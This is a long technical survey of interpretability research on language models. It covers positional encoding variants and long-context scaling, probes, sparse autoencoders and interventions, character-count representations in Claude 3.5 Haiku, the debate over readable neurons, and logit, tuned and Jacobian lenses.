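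The explanation for problems with longer inputs is that they turn the slow pairs to angles that did not occur in training. In SmolLM-360M, 11 of the 32 pairs in each head turn through less than a full circle within the training length of 2,048 tokens. Scaling avoids the new angles but changes the distances that the familiar ones represent. If a slow pair turns at half its old speed, a token 1,500 places back gets the angle that a token 750 places back used to get.

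Since slow pairs are used mostly by heads that match content, this should damage retrieval over long distances more than attention to neighbouring tokens. Gelberg and colleagues show this effect in two heads of Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model from Alibaba. YaRN hardly changed the average pattern of the positional head, but in the content-matching head it moved attention between the tokens around the number hidden in the text. They found that a model with YaRN behaved much like one that received only the most recent part of the text. The YaRN model's perplexity stayed steady, because nearby words are usually enough to predict the next one, but it missed numbers hidden further back.

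They conclude that explicit position encoding is itself a barrier to longer inputs. The evidence is strong for standard rotary encoding with scaling but weaker for explicit encoding in general, because T5's biases did well on the artificial tasks and some modified forms of rotary encoding also work better on long texts.

### Partial, polar and value rotation

Barbero and colleagues proposed the smallest modification, p-RoPE, which keeps the fastest-rotating fraction p of the dimension pairs and leaves the rest unrotated. An unrotated pair could raise the attention score of a particular token, such as the BOS token that Gemma 7B favors, at any distance.

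A 2-billion-parameter model without the slowest quarter of its rotations (p = 0.75) had a perplexity of 4.441 on Wikipedia text, compared with 4.463 for ordinary rotary encoding. On FlanV2 the scores were 6.4422 and 6.4429. These differences are too small to establish an improvement without repeated runs, but they suggest that the model doesn't need its slowest rotations. Rotating only a quarter of the pairs gave 4.530 on Wikipedia text, still well below the 4.859 for the model without position encoding. All of these models used texts of up to 8,000 tokens, so the expected benefit for much longer texts remains a conjecture.

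A more thorough change comes from Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding*. Their version, PoPE, prevents the content of queries and keys from shifting the distance at which a pair responds most strongly. It turns each component x of the query and key into a positive length, ln(1 + eˣ), and lets position alone set the angle. The score is

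Σ_c μ_q,c · μ_k,c · cos((n − m)θ_c + δ_c)

where m and n are the positions of query and key, the two μ are the lengths, and δ_c is a learned offset that is the same for every token.

One experiment tested PoPE on a task that combines content and position. Given a string such as "kTzbW", the model might have to name the letter two places to the left of "b", which is "T". After training on a million examples with strings longer than this one, models with PoPE answered 95% correctly and models with rotary encoding 11%. Leaving half of the rotary components unrotated raised the rotary models' accuracy only to 29%. The result shows that the rule is hard for a rotary model to learn from this much data, though one with eight layers could in principle solve the task in several steps.

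The gains on ordinary text were much smaller. Perplexity fell from 21.55 to 21.33 at 124 million parameters and from 15.85 to 15.45 at 774 million. One variant computed the lengths with ordinary rectification, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Content still couldn't shift the angle in this variant, but its perplexity at 124 million parameters was 21.55, the same as with rotary encoding. Separating content from position is therefore not enough to produce the gain on ordinary text, which must depend partly on the smoother function.

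PoPE seems to help with long texts. Models trained with it on 1,024-token sequences predicted books well at lengths up to 10,240 tokens without further training. Rotary models deteriorated sharply, and models fine-tuned with YaRN failed beyond the 4,096 tokens used in fine-tuning. Since PoPE keeps an explicit encoding at every layer, this is the best evidence against the view that explicit position information necessarily prevents models from handling longer inputs. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues instead attribute the difficulty to the interaction between content and angle.

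*RoVE* (García-Castellanos, Weiler and Bekkers, 2026) rotates the values and leaves the scores unchanged. It rotates each value by an angle proportional to its position, takes the weighted average, and then rotates the result back by the angle for the query's position. The same value therefore ends up with a different rotation if it is three places back than if it is one place back.

Rotating the values breaks the proof that a rotary model produces the same hidden vector throughout a text of identical tokens. Suppose a head attends evenly to the current and earlier tokens, and its values have length 1 and a single pair of coordinates, which turns 1 radian per token. The output then has length 1 at position 0, 0.88 at position 1 and 0.69 at position 2. Position enters the residual stream directly, even though every token has the same value before rotation.

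In a 354-million-parameter model, RoVE lowered perplexity from 15.64 to 15.52 at the training length of 1,024 tokens. With YaRN, at 4,096 tokens, it lowered perplexity from 48.6 to 18.4. At 16,384 tokens, perplexity was still 125, far too high for practical use. García-Castellanos and colleagues suggest that the scores and values stay better matched because both rotate in the same way, but they haven't tested this.

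The next table compares each method with ordinary rotary encoding at text lengths used in training. The data differ between rows, so only the two perplexities within a row are comparable.

| Method | Parameters | Rotary | Modified | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p-RoPE, p = 0.75 | 2 billion | 4.463 | 4.441 | 0.5% |
| PoPE | 774 million | 15.85 | 15.45 | 2.5% |
| RoVE | 354 million | 15.64 | 15.52 | 0.8% |

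None of these experiments shows whether the gains would hold in models as large as today's leading ones. PoPE's advantage didn't shrink as models grew from 124 to 774 million parameters, which is encouraging, but that range is narrow.

### Encodings in large open models

Large open models have mostly kept rotary encoding. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues list Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 among those that use it. DeepSeek-V4, which appeared in 2026, also rotates queries and keys and uses YaRN, according to García-Castellanos and colleagues.

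Rotary encoding usually leaves values unchanged, but in DeepSeek-V4, unlike its predecessors, it rotates them, which matters for reading the model's vectors. The model shares one compressed vector between keys and values to save memory, so rotating the key also rotates the value. It then applies the reverse rotation to the attention output, which amounts to the same operation as RoVE.

Other designs combine rotary encoding with NoPE. Gelberg and colleagues include RNoPE-SWA, SWAN-GPT and p-RoPE in this group. In their comparison, the RNoPE-SWA model retrieved more numbers than the plain rotary model on all three tests but fewer than the DroPE model. They compared models of only one small size, so the results provide little evidence of how such mixtures perform in a large model with much more training.

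### What a model must encode for itself

DroPE shows that a model can do without position encoding once it has learned the language. Kazemnejad and colleagues had already proved that a model without encoding can track position if it has the right weights. But training a model without encoding on 16 billion tokens did not produce weights as good as those of the model that started with rotary encoding, which needed only 2 billion more tokens after the encoding was removed. The main difficulty therefore seems to be learning to track position through the causal mask, not a lack of capacity to do so.

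Removing the rotation should also change what the hidden vectors contain. Attention heads can no longer find the previous token from the rotation angles alone, so the model has to write some information about position or word order into the vectors first, much as GPT-2 small does when its position table is blurred.

Training the same position probe on a model before and after DroPE would test this explanation directly. If it is right, position should be easier to recover from the early and middle layers after recalibration. The comparison would need an untrained model without encoding as a baseline.

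## Probes, feature dictionaries and interventions on hidden vectors

A position probe tests for one quantity that the researcher chose in advance. The same method works for any property that someone can label, such as a word's part of speech. Other methods search the hidden vectors without labels, and most of these assume that a model represents each concept with its own direction.

### Concepts as directions

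According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of hidden vectors, and the strength of the concept as distance along that direction. A hidden vector is then roughly a weighted sum,

h ≈ x₁f₁ + x₂f₂ + x₃f₃ + …

where each f is a feature direction of length 1 and each x measures how strongly that concept is present.

Perpendicular directions would keep the concepts apart, but a space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 of them. Superposition is the idea that models fit in more concepts by using directions that are not quite perpendicular. The smallest example puts three features into two dimensions, 120 degrees apart:

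f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.866), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.866)

To read a feature, take the dot product of its direction with the hidden vector and replace a negative result with zero.

| Active features | Hidden vector | Dot products with f₁, f₂, f₃ | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| f₁ and f₂ | (0.5, 0.866) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

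One active feature can be read perfectly, two can each be read at half strength, and three cancel. The arrangement therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning that they are rarely active together. If each is independently active 5% of the time, two or more are active together in about 0.7% of cases, compared with half of cases if each is active 50% of the time. Small networks trained on artificial data learn arrangements of this kind when the features are sparse.

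Interference is much weaker in higher dimensions. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04 in magnitude, so hidden vectors could represent far more than 768 features if few are active at once.

### Linear probes and control tasks

A linear probe looks for one such direction. For a property that is either present or absent, it computes

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

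and training adjusts the vector w and the number b until p is close to 1 when the property is present and close to 0 when it is absent. Barez and colleagues date the heyday of this method to 2016–2019, when researchers probed for syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length.

A probe is a trained model, so it may learn the property instead of finding it in the vectors. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks to detect this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "dog" is always type 3 and "bites" always type 1, and trained the same kind of probe to predict the labels. Because the labels are random, the probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real property minus its accuracy on the random labels.

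A hypothetical probe that scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on random labels is poor evidence that the vectors encode parts of speech, because memorising words could account for most of its success. A probe that scores 96% and 70% is better evidence. Larger probes with their own layers can memorise more, which is one reason to prefer linear probes. Testing a probe on words absent from its training data also helps rule out memorisation.

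### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only what someone thought to label. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a separate small network that learns to rebuild a model's hidden vectors from a long list of features, of which only a few may be active at a time. As Zhang and colleagues describe, researchers train it on the vectors from one place in the model, whose own weights stay frozen. For a hidden vector h, it computes

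aⱼ = max(0, eⱼ·h + bⱼ)

ĥ = c + Σⱼ aⱼfⱼ

Here aⱼ is the activation of feature j, and ĥ is the rebuilt vector. Training finds the vectors eⱼ, which detect features, the directions fⱼ, which rebuild the vector, and the offsets b and c. The set of directions is the dictionary. In the standard version, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σⱼ aⱼ

The first term penalises reconstruction error and the second penalises large activations, with λ setting the balance. The directions must keep a fixed length, because otherwise training could reduce the second term by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to compensate.

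This loss introduces a small error. If h is exactly f₁, with c at zero and only that feature active, the loss is (1 − a)² + λa, which is lowest at a = 1 − λ/2. With λ at 0.1, a is 0.95 instead of 1. Newer designs change the penalty to avoid this error.

The part of the vector that the dictionary misses is a bigger worry. A dictionary that explains 90% of the variance leaves an error about a third as long as the vector's distance from the mean (√0.1 ≈ 0.32). If the model uses something in that error, the list of active features omits it. Researchers can check for this by replacing the original vector h with the reconstruction ĥ and measuring how much the model's predictions worsen.

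Readable features are also weaker evidence of what a network has learned than they seem. Heap and colleagues (2025) found high scores for automatic labels in dictionaries trained on transformers with random weights. A random network still turns different tokens into different vectors, so a dictionary can contain a "dog" feature even though the network has learned nothing about dogs. Barez and colleagues list other problems, including features that never activate, duplicate features, and features that differ when training starts from another random seed.

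### Patching and steering

Probes and feature dictionaries don't show that the model uses what they find, because they don't change the model's computation. Patching changes the computation. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", copies a hidden vector from the second run into the first at the same layer and token position, and lets the first run continue. If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, something in the copied vector affects the answer.

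A vector contains many things, so replacing all of it doesn't identify which of them mattered. Researchers can narrow it down by replacing or ablating only the part that lies in a few chosen directions.

In steering, researchers add a multiple of one direction to a hidden vector, h′ = h + αf, and check whether the output shifts as the direction's name would suggest. Large values of α can push the vector well outside the range the model normally produces, so an effect seen at large α doesn't always carry over to ordinary use.

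### Days and months on a circle

A single direction suits concepts that come in degrees, but it works poorly for days of the week, because putting Monday at 1 and Sunday at 7 places two neighbouring days farthest apart. Arranging the days in a circle keeps Sunday next to Monday. Engels and colleagues (2024) grouped dictionary features that point in similar directions and found circles for the days of the week and the months of the year in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B.

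If the months are spaced evenly around a circle, adding one month is a turn of 30 degrees. Four months after November is a turn of 120 degrees, which ends at March without any special rule for the end of the year. Engels and colleagues asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions of this kind about days and months, then moved the hidden vector to another point on the circle. The answers shifted towards the day or month at that point, so the models use the circle to answer.

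A linear probe could still find either of the circle's two coordinates. But neither coordinate is a concept by itself, so the circle doesn't fit the idea that each direction represents one concept.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) is the most thorough study of a curved representation. This one represents the number of characters on the current line, which no position encoding supplies. Models learn where to break lines from text that often has a limited line width, such as source code, old emails and court rulings. The paper explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by the authors' employer, Anthropic, does this.

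In the main example, lines hold at most 50 characters, and the current line has reached 42 at the word "called". The next word should be "aluminum", which needs ten characters with its leading space and full stop. Only eight are left, so the model should start a new line, and it gives the newline token a probability of 0.79.

To predict a line break, the model needs the character count, the line width and the length of the next word. Tokens do not include character counts, and nothing in the text marks the margin. A position encoding could at most indicate how many tokens back the last newline was, and twelve tokens might contain 30 characters or 80. Still, when Gurnee and colleagues rewrapped ordinary prose to widths from 15 to 150 characters, the model usually broke lines in the right places from the third line on.

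A linear probe after layer 1 recovers the count almost perfectly, explaining 98.5% of its variance, but the hidden vectors vary with the count along more than one direction. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 hidden vectors for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve. Six directions are needed to capture 95% of the variation. In the first three, the curve looks like a helix, much as GPT-2's position table does. A linear probe can still recover the count from such a curve because the curve can advance steadily in one direction while it winds around in others, like the thread of a screw.

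Gurnee and colleagues' dictionary of ten million features, trained on several layers at once, splits this curve into pieces. Ten features respond to the character count, each over its own range, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and the ranges widen as the count grows. Usually two are active, and their relative strength indicates the point on the curve between them. The researchers call the extra effort of understanding many pieces instead of one curve a "complexity tax". The pieces are fairly stable, since dictionaries of different sizes produced very similar ranges.

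The curve is a compromise that uses six dimensions and can keep all the vectors at a similar length while still separating them. A separate perpendicular direction for each of the 150 counts would use far too many dimensions. A single straight line would need very long vectors for the largest counts, the same drawback as for GPT-2's positions.

Squeezing many values into few dimensions also produces ripples. As two counts move apart, the similarity of their vectors falls below zero and then rises again. Gurnee and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which the values lie on a circle and each vector should resemble only its closest neighbours. The best approximation in five dimensions keeps a constant and the two slowest waves. If the peak is very narrow, the similarity at angle θ is about

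s(θ) = (1 + 2cos θ + 2cos 2θ) / 5

which is 1 at 0 degrees, 0 at 72, −0.25 at about 104, and back up to 0.2 at 180. The ripples therefore need no purpose of their own. The same reasoning may apply to the waves in GPT-2's position table, which Gurnee and colleagues mention as an early example.

### Changing the count

To test whether the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the count in the "aluminum" example. If μ_c is the average hidden vector for count c, the change is

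h′ = h − μ₄₂ + μ_c

The intervention changed only a six-dimensional part of the hidden vectors, in three neighbouring early layers and at the last two tokens. This was enough to change whether the model inserted a line break.

They also removed the count directions from an early layer. This sharply raised the model's loss where the next token was a newline and had little effect elsewhere. The result supports both the claim that the model uses these directions and the name "character count", since damage to some general-purpose part of the vector should have harmed other predictions too.

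### Comparing the count with the line width

At each newline token, the model stores the width of the line that just ended, on a curve much like the one for the count. Some attention heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, compare this width with the count. The query comes from the current token and contains the count, while the key comes from the newline and contains the width.

In the residual stream, the vector for a character count is most similar to the vector for the equal line width, but their cosine similarity is only about 0.25. Gurnee and colleagues found that multiplying the vectors by a boundary head's query and key matrices raises the peak similarity close to 1 and moves it to a width slightly larger than the count. In effect, the matrices shift the curve of count vectors relative to the curve of width vectors, as a fixed rotation shifts every sinusoidal position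 embedding by the same number of positions. The head then attends strongly to the newline when the line is nearly full, whatever the line width.

The head could not do this if the count and the width were each represented along a single direction. It could only multiply the count by the width, which gives 48 × 50 = 2,400 for a line that is almost full and 50 × 100 = 5,000 for one that is half empty.

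The model uses about three of these heads in a layer, each with a different offset. One head gives nearly the same output with 5 characters left as with 17, but the other heads' outputs differ between those two cases, so the sum of the outputs distinguishes all the values that matter. Removing the relevant directions again mainly harmed the prediction of newlines, and substituting a different number of remaining characters changed the prediction.

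Late in the model, the number of characters left and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular directions, which makes it easy to compare them and decide whether the word fits. For example, if eight characters are left and the next word has ten, the vector might be (8, 10). Its dot product with (−1, 1) is 2, and a positive result means the line should break. For a five-character word the result is −3, so the word fits. If both numbers lay along the same direction, the vector would contain only their sum, and ten characters left with an eight-character word would look the same as eight characters left with a ten-character word.

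On real text, a flat boundary of this kind ranks a position followed by a newline above one that isn't in 91% of pairs. Some of the errors come from the model's guess about the next word. The account is incomplete for words of several tokens and doesn't cover how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines.

### Where the count comes from

The token embeddings contain information about each token's length in characters. Attention heads in the first two layers use this to count characters from the last newline, which serves as a reference point much as BOS does in the proof that a causal model can recover position.

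Head 1 in layer 0 is typical. For about four tokens after a newline, it attends to the newline. After that, its attention spreads over the preceding four to eight tokens. The attention still on the newline indicates roughly how many tokens have passed. The head converts this token count into characters at about four per token and corrects the estimate if the recent tokens are unusually long or short.

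Other heads do the same with different offsets. Each layer 0 head writes along nearly a single direction, and the curve appears only when the model adds the heads' outputs. Five of these heads together explain 93% of the variance in the count, and eleven heads from the first two layers explain 97%.

Some of the counting heads, which normally attend from one newline to the previous one, also attend to the characters "@@", which mark the start of a section in listings of code changes. If this account is right, "@@" should disturb the count in ordinary prose. Gurnee and colleagues inserted it into the "aluminum" example without changing the length of the line, and the newline prediction broke down. Of 180 two-character strings tested, most lowered the newline's probability only moderately. The few that lowered it sharply were mostly code symbols, and the drop tended to be larger when the string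 drew more of the heads' attention.

Gurnee and colleagues first tried probes and patching alone and made little progress, because they were probing for quantities that the model doesn't represent separately, such as a mixture of position and line width. They found the right quantities using the feature dictionary, though dozens of its features looked like vague "newline" features until they were tested on text with controlled line widths.

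### The count in open models

Outsiders can't inspect Claude 3.5 Haiku, so they have to attempt replication on other models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) wrapped 1,000 web documents to a line width of 150 characters and looked for the same curve.

| Model | Newlines predicted correctly | Best linear probe: variance explained | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.9% | 87% | 11 |
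| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | 85% | 5 |
| Pythia 410M | 63.8% | 72% | 6 |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% (all sizes) | 36% | 6 |

The models that break lines well have a smooth, ordered curve, while GPT-2's curve is much less clear. The largest GPT-2 does far worse than the much smaller Pythia model, so size isn't the main factor. T-Tech suspects the difference comes from the training data.

The curves differ from Haiku's. Just three directions capture 94–98% of the variation in every model except GPT-2, and the best layer is never one of the first two. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, the curve makes about one turn per line, but every line was 150 characters wide, so we can't tell whether it would still do so at other widths. T-Tech ran no interventions, so its results show that the count can be recovered from these models, but not whether the models use it.

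### Other positions that models construct

Models learn to compute several kinds of position, including character count. In the same study, Gurnee and colleagues found features for the row and column of a table cell. Other features respond to how much room was left at the end of the previous line. This helps predict the next word because, if a line ended nine characters short of the limit, the next word was probably too long to fit.

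In *Tiny Mech Interp Projects*, Neel Nanda discusses an example from GPT-2 small. Given "When Anna and Ben went to the shop, Ben gave a drink to", the model should predict "Anna". Some of the heads involved pass on whether the right name is the first or the second in the sentence. An earlier study found that their outputs still worked when patched between sentence patterns that put the names at different token positions, so the heads must convey the order of the names rather than their token positions. Nanda points out that this takes less information than passing on the name itself, since "first or second" takes one bit and the name could be any of hundreds.

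Nanda also tested whether GPT-2 small tracks word number as distinct from token number. Each prompt had a fixed opening followed by seven random words of one to three tokens. He trained a linear probe after layer 3 to predict which of the seven words had just ended. The probe was often right even among words that ended at the same token position, though it was much less accurate on the later words. He used different words for training and testing, so the probe can't have just memorised them.

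This result is weaker than the one about names. Token position and word number were still correlated in the data, and a single-token word begins with a space, which gives the probe another clue. Nanda says he did not show that the model uses the information. He guesses that models count from a nearby anchor such as a full stop, so that they represent "third word of this sentence" but nothing like "word 98". The line-break study found this kind of counting in a much larger model, with the newline as the anchor.

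### The dispute over readable neurons

All of this work looks for directions and curves because individual neurons seemed unreadable. A neuron here is one component of the intermediate vector inside a feed-forward layer. Many neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity, and superposition became the standard explanation.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was a misdiagnosis. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and had helped establish the original view. One famous neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he now thinks both contain a pointed V shape, which the neuron also detects in flames and fox faces.

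Cammarata's general explanation is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron learns during training to detect things related to what it already detects. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He also retrained InceptionV1 with architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. Across versions spanning a 300-fold range of sizes, smaller networks had neurons for broader concepts, such as cars in general, rather than neurons that mixed unrelated concepts.

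A preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A pole is presumably the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warns that the two figures are not comparable. One reason is that they come from different models. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a closer comparison. Cammarata judged about 70% of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL, the model used in the 2023 project, to have one main meaning. But the tools had also changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a better theory.

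According to IBTimes UK, Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Cammarata himself says that the percentages depend on the threshold, such as whether to count weak activations. This matters because someone who sees the "iy" neuron active still has to look at the text to know which of its two meanings is present, even though the neuron's history explains how they came to share it.

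According to the Hindustan Times, Nanda also objects that understanding some of what a neuron does can't guarantee a complete picture, because the neuron may do something quite different in combination with others. The line-break study gives a harmless example of an incomplete picture. The outputs of attention heads affect the count about four times as much as the feed-forward layers do, so even a perfect label for every neuron would leave out most of the mechanism.

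Readable neurons wouldn't rule out superposition in the hidden vectors either. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two. If two features have the perpendicular directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), each feature involves both neurons, so both neurons are polysemantic, but two features in two dimensions need no superposition. Superposition can also occur without polysemanticity, because neurons far outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream, by 192 to 1 in GPT-2 XL. Even if every neuron had a single clear meaning, their output directions could not all be perpendicular. Cammarata may be right about most neurons, but anyone who reads the residual stream still has to deal with overlapping directions.

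## Reading hidden vectors through the model's own vocabulary

Every transformer has an unembedding that turns vectors into words. A lens applies it to a vector from a middle layer, usually after some correction, and produces a ranked list of tokens that anyone can read without training a probe or labelling features. But the unembedding is trained only on vectors from the last layer, so the list isn't guaranteed to be meaningful for earlier layers.

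### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. It makes no correction at all. For the hidden vector hₗ after layer l, it computes

logit lens(hₗ) = softmax(W_U · norm(hₗ))

where W_U is the unembedding and norm is the model's final normalisation. ("Logit" is the usual name for a token's score before the softmax.) The residual stream gives some reason to expect this to work. Later layers only add to hₗ, so if they don't add much, hₗ already resembles the final vector. This is a reasonable assumption near the end of the model.

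Earlier layers may represent a concept with a different direction from the one the unembedding uses. Suppose the unembedding rows for "red" and "Mars" are (1, 0) and (0, 1), but a middle layer represents Mars as (1, 0), which later layers rotate by 90 degrees to (0, 1). Applied to that middle layer, the logit lens gives "red" instead of "Mars".

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) compared several lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They number depth from 0 at the first layer to 100 at the last. On a question that requires identifying Mars before answering "red", the logit lens showed both words in the upper layers, but below depth 58 it produced fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

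The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, learns a correction for each layer:

tuned lens(hₗ) = softmax(W_U · norm(Aₗhₗ + bₗ))

Training adjusts the matrix Aₗ and the vector bₗ so that the result matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. This makes the tuned lens the best of these methods at predicting the next token from a middle layer, but a poor guide to how the model reaches that prediction, because the lens can learn to predict the answer from early clues. On the Mars question, its output was "red" from depth 38 onward, and "Mars" moved down the list.

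Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues found that Aₗ is practically the identity matrix in the earliest layers. Nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens in those layers comes from bₗ, which is the same for every input.

### English words in the middle layers

Wendler and colleagues (2024) applied the logit lens to Meta's Llama 2 models, using non-English prompts that each had a single correct next token. In the middle layers, the lens gave the English version of that token a higher probability than the version in the prompt's language. The version in the prompt's language became more probable only towards the final layers. This result alone doesn't show that the model translates the prompt into English, works out the answer and translates it back.

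But a lens can only output tokens. If a middle layer had a direction for the idea of a flower that belonged to no language, the lens would still have to rank tokens against it. The highest-ranked token would probably be English, because Llama 2's training data contained far more English than any other language. Wendler and colleagues favour a similar interpretation, in which the middle layers represent abstract concepts that lie closer to English than to other languages. A ranked list can't show which account is right, since we would expect English words under both. Changing the vectors can at least show whether the directions with English labels affect the model's output.

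### The averaged Jacobian

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, replaces the tuned lens's trained correction with a measurement of what the rest of the model does to a vector. This measurement is a table called the Jacobian. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in component i of the final vector per unit of change in component j of the hidden vector, for small changes.

A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the vector's general tendency to produce a word with whatever the model is doing in that particular text. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues therefore average:

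Jₗ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂hₗ,t

The average runs over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, over every position t in them, and over every position t′ from t to the end of the prompt. Later positions matter because a vector can influence a word the model writes several tokens later. If a direction raises the score of "lightning" in most contexts, that effect remains in the average. If it also raises the score of a comma in some contexts and lowers it equally in others, those effects cancel out.

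The result is one matrix per layer, which stands in for all the layers that follow:

J-lens(hₗ) = softmax(W_U · norm(Jₗhₗ))

Replacing Jₗ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens. In the two-dimensional example, Jₗ would be the 90-degree rotation, which turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), so the J-lens would correctly return "Mars". Each row of W_U Jₗ is the lens vector for one vocabulary token. Apart from normalisation, a token's score is the dot product of its lens vector with hₗ.

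This procedure doesn't train the J-lens to predict the next token, and the J-lens is worse at that than either of the older lenses, but it is better at finding intermediate steps. The researchers wrote six sets of prompts that require the model to compute a known word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Overall, the J-lens ranked that word higher than the other lenses did on all six sets, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of them. On two-step questions, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate word also changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the direction from either other lens.

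The lens beat both alternatives even when averaged over as few as 10 prompts, so the exact choice of text doesn't seem critical. A more basic limitation is that Jₗ is a linear map replacing nonlinear layers. Averaged responses to tiny changes may not predict the effect of a large change to a vector, so the interventions matter more than the readouts.

### The J-space

A vocabulary contains far more tokens than a hidden vector has components, so a weighted sum of enough lens vectors can match any hidden vector at all. To say that a vector is made of certain words therefore means little unless the number of words is limited. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues allow only k lens vectors at a time, typically no more than 25, and require positive weights:

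h ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₖvₖ

The J-space is the set of all vectors that can be written exactly this way. The J-space component of h is the point in the J-space closest to h, and the remainder is h minus that component. A sparse autoencoder splits vectors in a similar way, but someone has to work out what each feature means, whereas each lens vector is already labeled with a token.

In the middle layers, about 25 lens vectors are typically active, meaning that each improves the reconstruction more than a random direction would. Together they account for at most 10% of the variance in the hidden vectors, so most of the variance lies outside the J-space.

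Twenty-five active tokens also represent far fewer than 25 separate ideas. When the model had read only "shark" at the start of a list, the readout already contained "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". With lists of 80 words from one category, nearly the whole category appeared within the first few items, including words that came later in the list. The words in a readout are therefore often not ones the model has read. With unrelated words, the readout at any comma contained only about six of the words already read, and only one or two in any single layer.

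The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) also think that the figure of 25 overstates the content. In their invited commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, they point out that several tokens may describe facets of one object or scene, and suggest that the readout is perhaps best understood as a single context.

### Exchanging one word for another

To test whether the model uses these directions, the researchers exchange two of them. Let v_s be the lens vector of the word to remove and v_t the lens vector of its replacement. They first find the weights c_s and c_t for which c_s v_s + c_t v_t comes closest to h. Then they swap the weights:

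h′ = h + (c_t − c_s)v_s + (c_s − c_t)v_t

Suppose the lens vector for "soccer" is (1, 0, 0), the one for "rugby" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the hidden vector is (3.6, 0.8, 5). The weights are 3 for soccer and 1 for rugby. After the swap they are 1 and 3, and the vector is (2.8, 2.4, 5). The third component, which has nothing to do with either word, hasn't changed.

The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the readout just before the model answered "Soccer". When they replaced soccer with rugby at every position, the model answered "Rugby".

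This result is partly built into the method, because the lens vectors come from measured effects on output tokens. A better test starts with representations that the researchers obtained without the lens. They recorded the hidden vector just before the model's reply to "Tell me about" a concept and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. The J-space component accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the variance of these concept vectors. The researchers then repeated the naming experiment with the J-space component and the remainder separately.

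They did the same for two-step questions such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model has to identify the spider before it can answer 8, but "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Here they averaged hidden vectors over many prompts that imply the same unstated word, and the J-space component accounted for roughly 10–15% of the variance.

| What the researchers exchanged | New item among the model's top five outputs | Answer implied by the new intermediate word ranked first |
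|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the relevant J-space weights held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The two columns come from different tasks and use different criteria, so the results are comparable only within a column. In both, a small part of the vector produces most of the effect. The last row shows that the remainder has almost no effect when the researchers prevent the relevant J-space weights from changing. Later layers therefore probably use the remainder to rebuild the J-space component, so a concept could be missing from a readout at one layer and still affect the answer through a later one.

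The 59% and 5% in the first column measure how effective the two directions are at equal strength, not how much each contributes at its natural size, because the researchers rescaled every change to the same size before comparing. A component with 6–7% of the variance is naturally only about a quarter as long as the whole concept vector (√0.065 ≈ 0.25).

### Unspoken steps in reasoning

On the web-spinning question, swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps gave the answer implied by the new intermediate word in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

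Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues found that swapping the intermediate word took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer, which suggests that later layers compute the answer from the animal. The lens vector for "spider" might instead contain some of the direction for "8", so that swapping it simply inserts a new answer, but then both swaps should work at the same depth.

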